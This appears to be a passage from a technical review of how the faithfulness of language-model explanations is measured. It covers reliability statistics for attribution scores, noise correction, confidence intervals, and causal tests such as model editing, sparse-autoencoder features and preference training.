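For four synthetic questions, Achara and colleagues set stricter requirements that covered the values of the attributions as well as their order. Between smaller and larger samples, the median rank correlation had to be at least 0.95, the median cosine at least 0.99, and the median distance between the two vectors at most 10% of their length. The order of the tokens passed, but the values did not pass with either reference, because the distance was 34% with a zero embedding and 16% with real prompts.

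### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between the things measured:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between items}}{\text{variance between items} + \text{variance between repeats of one item}}$$

A score's reliability is 1 if every repeat of an item gives the same value and near 0 if repeats of one item differ as much as different items do.

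Gevaert and colleagues used nearly the same quantity to test Sensitivity-n, a measure of attribution quality. Sensitivity-n removes random sets of pixels and checks how well their attributions predict the change in the model's output. They computed it 100 times for each of 256 images and reported the variance between repeats as a share of the total variance, which is roughly one minus the intraclass correlation. On large photographs, this share was much larger for Sensitivity-n than for a version that removes whole segments of the picture. A photograph has so many possible sets of pixels that 100 of them are a poor sample. Long prompts could cause the same problem, and adding up contributions over phrases or sentences may similarly reduce it.

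*Krippendorff's alpha* comes from research on human raters. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose we rank five explanations of one answer by their agreement with LIME, using two runs of LIME. The explanations' ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the first run and, in the same order, 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 with the second. The average squared difference is 0.8 between an explanation's two ranks and 4.44 across all pairs of the ten ranks. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.8/4.44, or 0.82 (own calculation).

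Tomsett and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied alpha to attributions by treating each image as a rater. A single faithfulness measure ranks a set of attribution methods from best to worst on each image, and alpha measures how far the rankings agree across images. A low value implies that the ranking on the next image is largely unpredictable. The rankings were quite inconsistent, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) later tried to raise alpha by changing how the image model is trained.

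Gevaert and colleagues extended the test to eight datasets and found low values for most measures. In a worked example with 64 images, they discarded any measure with an alpha below 0.3. They recommended statistical tests on whole datasets, because a few images can easily give the wrong order.

The same calculation works for self-consistency, with questions as the raters and language models as the items being ranked. A low alpha could mean that the attributions are noisy, or that a model really is more self-consistent on some questions than on others. The only way to tell which is to repeat the attributions on the same questions.

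Neither statistic should give way to an ordinary correlation between two runs, because a correlation ignores shifts in level. Suppose three explanations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the first run and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the second (own calculations):

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---:|
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency version | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute-agreement version | 0.33 |
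| Krippendorff's alpha on the scores | 0 |

The explanations rank in the same order in every run, but a score of 0.3 could belong to the best or the worst of them, depending on the run. This doesn't affect choosing the best of three explanations from the same run, but it invalidates a rule such as "accept anything above 0.25" and any comparison of one model's scores with another's from a different run.

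The gap can be just as wide in real data. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), the same human ratings of several AI systems' output gave an alpha of 0.443 and an intraclass correlation of 0.888. The paper attributes this to some raters consistently giving higher marks than others while agreeing on which systems were better. Averaging must also account for part of the gap, since 0.888 is the reliability of the mean of all the raters. The mean of eight raters, each with a reliability of 0.5, would have a reliability of 0.89 (own calculation).

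A report should therefore name the version it used. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives the intraclass correlation for a single rater and for the average of all raters, with alpha as a second check. It follows the usual cut-offs, under which an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, one of 0.75 or more is excellent, and data with an alpha below 0.67 should not support conclusions. These are conventions for human raters, and nobody has shown that they suit attributions. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) calls reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity, so even high reliability would not establish what the score measures.

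### Correcting an agreement score for noise

Noise lowers the correlation between two vectors even if the true attributions agree perfectly. Treat each measured contribution as a true value plus an independent random error. The errors do not change how the two vectors vary together, on average, but they add to the variance of each. The expected correlation is therefore:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_a R_e}$$

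Here $R_a$ and $R_e$ are the reliabilities of the answer vector and the explanation vector. One can estimate each as the correlation between two runs on the same text. If the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, perfect agreement would produce an observed correlation of about $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55$, and an observed correlation of 0.20 implies a true one of about 0.37.

The formula is for Pearson correlation and is only approximate for Spearman. It also works for cosine similarity if the errors average zero and the reliabilities are cosines between repeated runs.

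The correction assumes that the errors in the two vectors are independent, which they may not be. If LIME removes the same random sets of words for the answer and for the explanation, an unlucky selection affects both vectors in similar ways and creates spurious agreement. Using different seeds for the two outputs avoids this. Low reliabilities also make the correction unstable. With the numbers above, an observed correlation of 0.60 would become 1.10, which is impossible. It is better to average the observed scores and the reliabilities over many questions and correct once than to correct each question separately.

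The correction also treats everything that repeats across runs as true. If Integrated Gradients gives undeserved credit to the same full stop in every run, the reliability is high and the full stop counts as real agreement. The corrected score should therefore accompany the raw score and the control, not replace them.

### Do five explanations of one answer really differ?

Noise could change how we interpret one of the main results from the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank. With LIME, the Spearman scores of the best and worst of the 8B model's five explanations for an ECQA answer differ by 0.27 on average. Admoni and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of real differences in consistency.

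Five random draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 0.27 between the highest and lowest of the five scores implies a standard deviation of about 0.115. The correlation between unrelated rankings of $m$ tokens has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, which is also about 0.115 when $m$ is 77 (own calculations).

The token count therefore matters, but the paper does not state it. The printed prompt suggests roughly 50 tokens, with about 30 for the instruction and labels, counting punctuation, and perhaps 20 to 25 for a short commonsense question with five brief options. The total would be higher if the chat format adds text. The length of the released attribution vectors would give the exact count, since each has one entry per token. With 50 tokens, unrelated rankings would give a gap of 0.33, which is larger than the one Admoni and colleagues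 observed.

The explanations are not completely unrelated to the answer, because the average correlation is 0.18. A fairer question is how much noise would produce the whole gap if all five explanations had the same true attributions. In that case the noise gives the scores a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{(1-R_e)/(m-1)}$, so (own calculations):

| Tokens compared | Reliability at which noise alone gives a gap of 0.27 |
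|---:|---:|
| 40 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.22 |
| 77 | 0 |
| 100 | Noise alone is not enough |

A reliability of 0.35 for LIME with 500 altered inputs would be poor but plausible. If the answer vector were equally noisy, correction would raise the average correlation from 0.18 to 0.52. The explanations could then hardly differ from one another and agree with the answer far better than the raw score suggests.

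Some evidence suggests that noise does not explain all of the differences between scores. Layer Integrated Gradients involves no random sampling, yet the scores of its best and worst explanations still differ by 0.15 on ECQA, so the wording of an explanation does affect its score under that method. Training the 8B model on the LIME rankings to prefer the highest-scoring explanations to the lowest-scoring ones also raised its average correlation on unseen ECQA questions from 0.182 to 0.206. If the reported margins are standard errors, that gain is about seven times the standard error of the difference (own calculation). Training on pairs chosen purely by noise should not produce such a gain, although learning a broad habit, such as writing shorter explanations, might.

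Admoni and colleagues' plot of the scores by rank does not help to decide. It shows five well-separated curves for Spearman and five overlapping ones for cosine, but sorting numbers by their own size always separates them. If the five scores for each question were random noise, sorting them and averaging each rank over thousands of questions would still put the best score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the worst equally far below it. Admoni and colleagues used Spearman to pick the training pairs, but they don't say which score ordered the explanations in each half of the plot. If Spearman ordered both halves, the cosine curves would overlap more for that reason alone.

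Two checks would settle most of this. One is to rerun LIME with a new seed on the explanations that scored best and worst. The gap should shrink from 0.27 to about 0.09 if a third of the variance among the five scores is real, and stay the same if all of it is. The other is to group the questions by length, which needs no new runs. If the gap is pure noise, it should be about 0.33 at 50 tokens and 0.16 at 200, but there is no obvious reason for real differences between explanations to follow that curve.

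A single LIME score is currently too uncertain to show which of two explanations is more self-consistent. This uncertainty may also be why LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients agreed on the best explanation no more often than chance.

### When a score hardly varies

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and the older prompt-editing tests three times on 100 common-sense examples with seven models. The models wrote different explanations each time. The older tests' results varied considerably between runs, while CC-SHAP's standard deviation was very low. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that CC-SHAP is more robust because the input contributions are "almost equal" even when the text differs.

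Part of this stability comes from averaging each result over 100 examples, which divides independent noise by ten. If a single CC-SHAP score varied by 0.2 from run to run, the average would vary by 0.02, or 1% of the scale from −1 to 1. A pass-or-fail test in which each example had an even chance of passing would vary by 5 percentage points (own calculations). The older tests would therefore look less stable in such a plot even if every individual judgement were equally unreliable. A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise, though finding the same pattern in seven models partly compensates for this.

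The remaining stability has two possible causes, and high agreement between runs is consistent with both. The model may use the question in the same way whatever words it chooses for the explanation, in which case CC-SHAP is measuring a stable property of the model. Or the contributions may depend so little on what the explanation claims that a good explanation and a bad one would get the same score.

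Admoni and colleagues' results are consistent with either interpretation. Their cosines barely differ across five explanations of the same answer. CC-SHAP is also a cosine, so a few dominant words could be keeping both scores steady.

If CC-SHAP drops when the model has to justify an option it did not choose, then its stability across ordinary explanations is a strength; if it stays the same, the score is insensitive to content. The intraclass correlation also helps because it compares the variation between runs with the variation between questions. A score that never changes has neither, so the formula does not give it a high value.

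### Intervals for averages over questions

Most papers report an average over a dataset, and that average needs a confidence interval. The *bootstrap* is a convenient way to get one. It draws as many questions as the dataset contains, allowing repeats, computes their average score, and does this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these averages.

Achara and colleagues tested 100 questions. For each one, they set the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero, measured how much the model's uncertainty changed, and subtracted the average change for 20 randomly chosen tokens. They then resampled the questions 10,000 times, keeping each question's top token and random tokens together so that the interval would describe the advantage over chance directly. For the SmolLM3-3B classifier, the average advantage was 0.038, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.053. Resampling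 should keep an agreement score and its control together in the same way.

The question is the unit to resample. The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank has 428,000 explanations but only 21,445 questions, and several explanations of one answer share the same answer vector. Treating the explanations as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow.

The number of questions determines how small a difference a study can detect. If Admoni and colleagues' margins are standard errors, the Spearman correlation with LIME has a standard deviation of about 0.076 across ECQA questions. With 100 such questions, the 95% interval around the average would be about ±0.015. For CC-SHAP, with 100 examples per task and an assumed standard deviation of 0.2, the interval would be about ±0.04. The two LLaMA 2 chat models' scores on E-SNLI, 0.13 and 0.15, would be indistinguishable, but the gap between the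 smaller chat model and its base model, which scored −0.11, would be clear (own calculations).

With a fixed budget, more questions are better than more runs per question. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 between questions, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Five runs on each of 100 questions give the mean score a standard error of 0.0075, while one run on each of 500 questions gives 0.0052 (own calculation). Repeated runs on a subset of perhaps 50 questions are still necessary to estimate the reliability. Repeated runs are also necessary to judge individual explanations.

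Resampling questions does not capture errors that affect every question at once. Using one collection of reference prompts throughout can shift all the scores in the same direction without widening the interval. Repeating part of the study with a second collection shows how large that shift is.

An average also doesn't show how often the effect occurs, so Gevaert and colleagues report the share of images on which one attribution method beats another. DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT had very similar overall results, but DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of the images in a large photograph dataset by most measures and lost on the majority of images of handwritten digits. For self-consistency, the equivalent is the share of questions on which the real explanation scores higher than its control. An average advantage of 0.05 could come from a small gain on nearly every question or a large gain on a few.

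## Checking whether higher agreement means a more faithful explanation

An agreement score can be almost perfectly repeatable and above chance, yet still measure something other than faithfulness. To find out what it measures, researchers need either explanations whose faithfulness they already know or an experiment that changes part of the model to show what its answer depended on.

### Explanations of known faithfulness

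In an early test of this kind, *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) used explanations that only restate the answer to examine measures of how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer. The answer itself should help most, so a good measure should give a restated answer its highest score. But on E-SNLI, the explanation-quality score from Wiegreffe and colleagues' removal test gave the restated answer an average of −1.7 percentage points, which would mean that seeing the answer made it slightly harder to predict. None of the existing measures passed all the checks. The approach is hard to extend to agreement scores, because a restated answer contains no reasons and nobody knows what its attribution vector should look like.

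The edited models of Zaman and Srivastava provide more informative cases. As in the earlier example about the capital of France, each question comes with a faithful and an unfaithful explanation for the same answer. *Causal diagnosticity* is the share of the $n$ pairs in which a measure $F$ gives the faithful explanation $e_i$ a higher score than the unfaithful one $e_i'$:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[F(e_i) > F(e_i')\big]$$

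A perfect measure would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. There are four tasks:

- **Fact checking.** The question is "Is Rihanna a singer?" One version of the model encodes that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both should answer no.
- **Analogies.** "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___" has the same answer whether the model relies on "capital of" or on "city in". The edit makes another city the capital, so that only "city in" still works.
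- **Counting.** Of a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit, two are fruits. The answer is still two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
- **Multi-step questions.** The answer follows from a chain of facts, and the edit changes one of them without changing the answer.

In the main experiments, the "edit" is a new fact at the start of the prompt, with an instruction to use it. The explanations are also written in advance to match each edit, which guarantees that they mention it. The table gives the results for CC-SHAP, the cosine comparison of Shapley values, with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

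| Task | Qwen, explanation after answer | Gemma, explanation after answer | Qwen, reasoning before answer | Gemma, reasoning before answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fact checking | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Analogies | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| Counting | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Multi-step | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

The highest and lowest results all come from the analogies, where the edits often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing the perplexity of the two explanations, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. The faithful explanation should have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogies, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts. If an edit fails, the wrong explanation may be labeled "faithful".

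The analogies also confound faithfulness with wording. "City in" is true in both versions of the model, so only the version with the altered capital can separate the two explanations. In that version, the faithful explanation always has the form "Paris is a city in France" and the unfaithful one "The capital of France is Paris". If CC-SHAP scores one pattern slightly higher than the other, its result will be close to 0 or 1 whatever the model relied on. Gemma's 0.94 and Qwen's 0.32 could simply reflect opposite effects of the same wording.

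Without the analogies, CC-SHAP's results range from 0.47 to 0.60 and average 0.53 (own calculation). Some are reliably above 0.5. For example, guessing would rarely produce 0.551 on 1,000 counting questions. But a measure that scores 0.551 still ranks the wrong explanation higher 45% of the time.

This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier argument about the capital of France, since two explanations that draw on the same words of the question should get similar scores. The design also makes the task harder for CC-SHAP, because the added fact stays fixed at the start of the prompt and does not enter the vectors. If that fact is "Berlin is the capital of France", an explanation that mentions Berlin probably depends heavily on it, but the comparison covers only the question and so omits the part of the input that best separates the two explanations.

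The counting task is a fairer test because the two explanations use different words from the question. The grape is described as a fruit in one and the countertop in the other. CC-SHAP does no better there, with results between 0.47 and 0.55. However, the count depends on all three objects, so the answer vector may give them similar weights and match both explanations about equally.

Noise in the Shapley values could also hide a real difference. Suppose that every faithful explanation has the same small advantage and that noise reverses the order in 45% of the pairs. Averaging the values over 25 runs would then raise the success rate from 55% to about 74% (own calculation). If the rate stayed at 55% after averaging, noise would not be the reason it was low.

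### Ties and repeated tests

The formula for diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure, which penalises measures that only give a yes or a no. If such a measure answered at random, it would score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one in 25% of pairs, lower in 25% and the same in 50% (own calculation). Its diagnosticity would be 0.25, although it would be no worse than guessing.

One of the older tests replaces the model's reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On fact checking with Qwen, its diagnosticity is 0.008 as a yes/no test and 0.824 when the score is how much the answer's probability changes. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic than binary ones. Continuous scores retain more information, but much of this gap must come from ties. Counting each tie as half a success would make the comparison fairer. CC-SHAP is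 continuous and should rarely tie, so 0.5 is the right benchmark for it.

None of the other measures was dependable either. The test with dots scored 0.824 with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma on the same task. The most reliable test, which checks whether the answer stays the same after the reasoning is paraphrased, scored significantly above 0.5 in only five of eight comparisons.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen, editing the model's weights instead of its prompt. Across the eight measures, the two methods' results correlated at 0.90 to 0.96, which they call strong agreement. This agreement comes mostly from two yes/no measures that were near zero with both methods. Without those two, the correlation drops from 0.91 to −0.37 for fact checking and from 0.96 to 0.15 for counting, but stays at 0.89 for the analogies (own calculations). For fact checking and counting, the ranking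 of the remaining measures therefore depends on the editing method.

CC-SHAP itself changed little on fact checking and counting, where it scored between 0.49 and 0.58 after edits to the weights. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, CC-SHAP scored between 0.41 and 0.58 on the three tasks other than analogies. Artificial explanations and prompt edits therefore don't fully explain its weak results. All the CC-SHAP tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because the method was too slow for the larger ones.

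### Overlap inside the model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked at a model's internal features instead of its input. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the model's internal activity into a short list of active features from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. They ran five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions and took these steps:

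1. Get the model's answer to the question directly, and record which features are active at the position of the answer.
2. Have the model write out its reasoning first, then record the features at the position of the answer again.
3. Measure the overlap between the two sets of features, using cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity and the share of the direct answer's activity that recurs after reasoning.
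4. Remove the shared features from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

They repeated this at each layer, and the overlap was generally high. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the average cosine was 0.91. But removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by only 0.145 on average.

Overlap also poorly predicted which answers depended most on the shared features. For each combination of model and dataset, Wang and colleagues averaged across layers the Spearman correlation between overlap and the fall in probability. The averages ranged from −0.02 to 0.22, and the mean for cosine was 0.11 (own calculation). They then split the questions at the median on both quantities. Questions with high overlap had a large fall in probability 54% of the time, compared with 50% for all questions, which is the 8% increase they report.

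Two features of the causal measure could weaken these correlations. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.4 cannot lose more than 0.4, so the fall depends partly on the model's confidence. The fall also has a ceiling of 1. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, the median fall was 1.00 after rounding, so the top half of the questions had almost no variation for overlap to predict. But the correlation was also only 0.14 for Gemma-2-2B on LogiQA, where the median fall was 0.21, so the ceiling can explain the weak correlations only in part, at most.

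The causal measure is not a direct test of faithfulness either. Wang and colleagues showed that removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features, but almost the same effect as removing the same number of the strongest features. The shared features may largely be the strongest ones, and removing those could damage almost any answer, whether or not the written reasoning was faithful. Some shared features are also active on nearly every question. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, leaving in place the features shared on more than 90% of questions reduced the effect to 30% of its original size.

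Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for the faithfulness of written reasoning and that every existing measure is a proxy. In a small comparison, their measure correlated with older ones at about 0.10 to 0.30. They included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. This avoids confusing faithfulness with a gain in accuracy, but it leaves out the cases where the reasoning clearly mattered because it changed the answer.

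The correlations themselves do not carry over to agreement between input attributions, for two reasons. First, an attribution estimates how much a word affected an output, while an active feature is only present, so agreement between attributions should be closer to a causal measure than overlap between active features is. Second, both of Wang and colleagues' measurements concern an answer, while an explanation vector concerns the writing of the explanation, which may draw on the question for different reasons.

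An intervention is still needed, because agreement between two vectors on "metal" and "melts" doesn't show that these words affected the answer and the explanation in the same way. Removing the words that score highly in both vectors would be close to circular with SHAP or LIME, which compute their scores by removing words. Changing the question's meaning would be more informative. If "melts" becomes "rusts" and the answer changes from gallium to iron, a researcher can check whether the explanation changes from melting to rusting. This check also covers what the explanation claims, which the vectors leave out.

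### Training a model to score higher

If agreement reflects faithfulness, training a model for higher agreement should make its explanations more faithful. Admoni and colleagues tried this with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. They used the explanations with the highest Spearman correlation as the preferred texts and those with the lowest as the rejected ones.

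They tested the trained model in two roles. In one, it explained answers that the original model had given. In the other, it wrote both the answers and the explanations. These are the average scores with LIME:

| Model and dataset | Statistic | Original model | Trained model explains the original's answers | Trained model answers and explains |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, ECQA | Spearman | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
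| | Cosine | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| 3B, ECQA | Spearman | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| | Cosine | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy | Spearman | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| | Cosine | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.159 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy | Spearman | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |
| | Cosine | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.069 |

Cosine hardly changes when only the explanations come from the trained model, and rises clearly only when the answers do too. The preference data contained only explanations, but the same weights produce the answers, so training must have changed how the model uses the question when it answers. Much of the improvement in cosine therefore depends on a change in the answers' attributions, so it does little to help someone who wants a better explanation of an existing model's answers. The results with Layer Integrated Gradients are less clear. For the 8B model on ECQA, cosine rose from 0.012 to 0.017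 in both roles.

The gains carried over to new datasets, mainly when the trained model both answered the questions and explained the answers. Models trained on ECQA or ARC-Easy improved their Spearman correlation by 9.5% to 14.3% on CODAH and ARC-Challenge. When the trained 8B model only explained the original model's answers on CODAH, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.183 or 0.188 depending on the training data.

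Admoni and colleagues also report that the trend holds for Qwen2.5-7B, but the effect is negligible. The lowest of the five scores rose on average from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

Training the 8B model to imitate the highest-scoring explanations, without including the rejected ones, lowered its average Spearman correlation on ECQA from 0.182 to 0.107. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the contrast between good and bad examples is essential. The drop is still surprising, because one would expect a model trained on its own best explanations to at least keep its score. Comparing the length and wording of the explanations before and after training might show why the correlation fell.

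### Why the gains may not mean greater faithfulness

The improvements did not carry over to other attribution methods. For models trained on Layer Integrated Gradients scores, the average Spearman correlation under LIME changed by between −0.005 and +0.004, about the size of the reported margins of error. Admoni and colleagues found the same lack of transfer in the other direction. They take this as evidence that self-consistency has several dimensions and that each attribution method captures a different one. This fits the earlier finding that LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients rank a model's explanations differently.

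Another possibility is that training exploited quirks of the attribution method. Admoni and colleagues reject this because they think exploiting "method-specific noise" would have lowered cosine similarity, which rose instead.

The argument works against some kinds of noise, because a model cannot learn to predict which random words LIME will remove next time, and the gains appeared on questions outside the training data. But a systematic quirk repeats on new questions, and it can raise both statistics because they use the same vectors.

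The metal example shows how agreement can rise without the explanation becoming more faithful. Suppose LIME gives the first word, "Which", 30 undeserved points in both the answer vector and the vector for Explanation 2. The Spearman correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.75 and the cosine from 0.43 to 0.63 (own calculations), although the real reasons behind the answer and the explanation haven't changed. The cosine improves more, even though nobody trained on it. A model could produce this effect by learning to write explanations that, like its answers, become less likely whenever padding tokens break up the question.

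So the rise in cosine could still come from a quirk of the method. Such a quirk would explain why the gain did not transfer between LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients, but so would the two methods measuring real but different properties. Testing the trained models with the same method and a different reference input would help separate these explanations. If the gain under LIME disappeared when real words replaced the padding tokens, the model would probably have adapted to the padding. Scoring the trained models' explanations on questions with edited facts would test faithfulness more directly.

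Admoni and colleagues ran two quality checks, but neither measures faithfulness. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations for plausibility, giving averages of 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by less than one percentage point. The training evidently did no obvious harm to plausibility or accuracy.

After a model has been trained on an agreement score, a higher score is weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful. Comparing the model with one that didn't have this training requires a measure that was not used in the training.

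### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Each of these tests assumes a definition of faithfulness. For Zaman and Srivastava, a faithful explanation states the fact that the edited model encodes. For Wang and colleagues, the reasoning must share internal features with the direct answer, and the answer must depend on those features. An explanation could meet one of these standards and fail the other.

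Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect such differences because the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but not every explanation makes a definite claim. For example, highlighting "metal" and "melts" doesn't specify whether those words are necessary for the answer or sufficient by themselves.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why two measures of faithfulness might disagree. People may hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may fill in a shared idea differently, or they may estimate the same quantity with different errors. To find out which applies, they rewrote eight existing criteria in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare, what counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The criteria all judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but they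 define different quantities, so more samples or better estimates would not make them agree. In this view, the measures disagree because people fill in a shared idea differently, so anyone who picks a measure has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

Their main example is credit in the United States, where a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. The notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short of approval, so a borderline approved applicant is a better reference than one with an excellent record.

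The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

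Shanklin and colleagues analyze only explanations that score or select input features, but the argument also applies to written explanations. For example, "Gallium melts at about 30 °C" could be a claim about which words of the question mattered, a fact the model used, or a step that led to the answer. Agreement between attributions is most relevant to the claim about words. Checking the claim about a fact requires something like editing the model, and checking the claim about a step requires changing the reasoning.

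A purpose can justify choosing one measure over another, but it does not show that the measure works. A developer who only wants to know whether an answer and its explanation used the same passage of a document has little reason to worry about CC-SHAP's results on fact checking, where the two explanations drew on the same question. The developer would still need to test the score on documents where the relevant passage is known. Evaluators should also choose the purpose and the measure before seeing any scores, since otherwise they could justify almost any result by finding a purpose that suits it.
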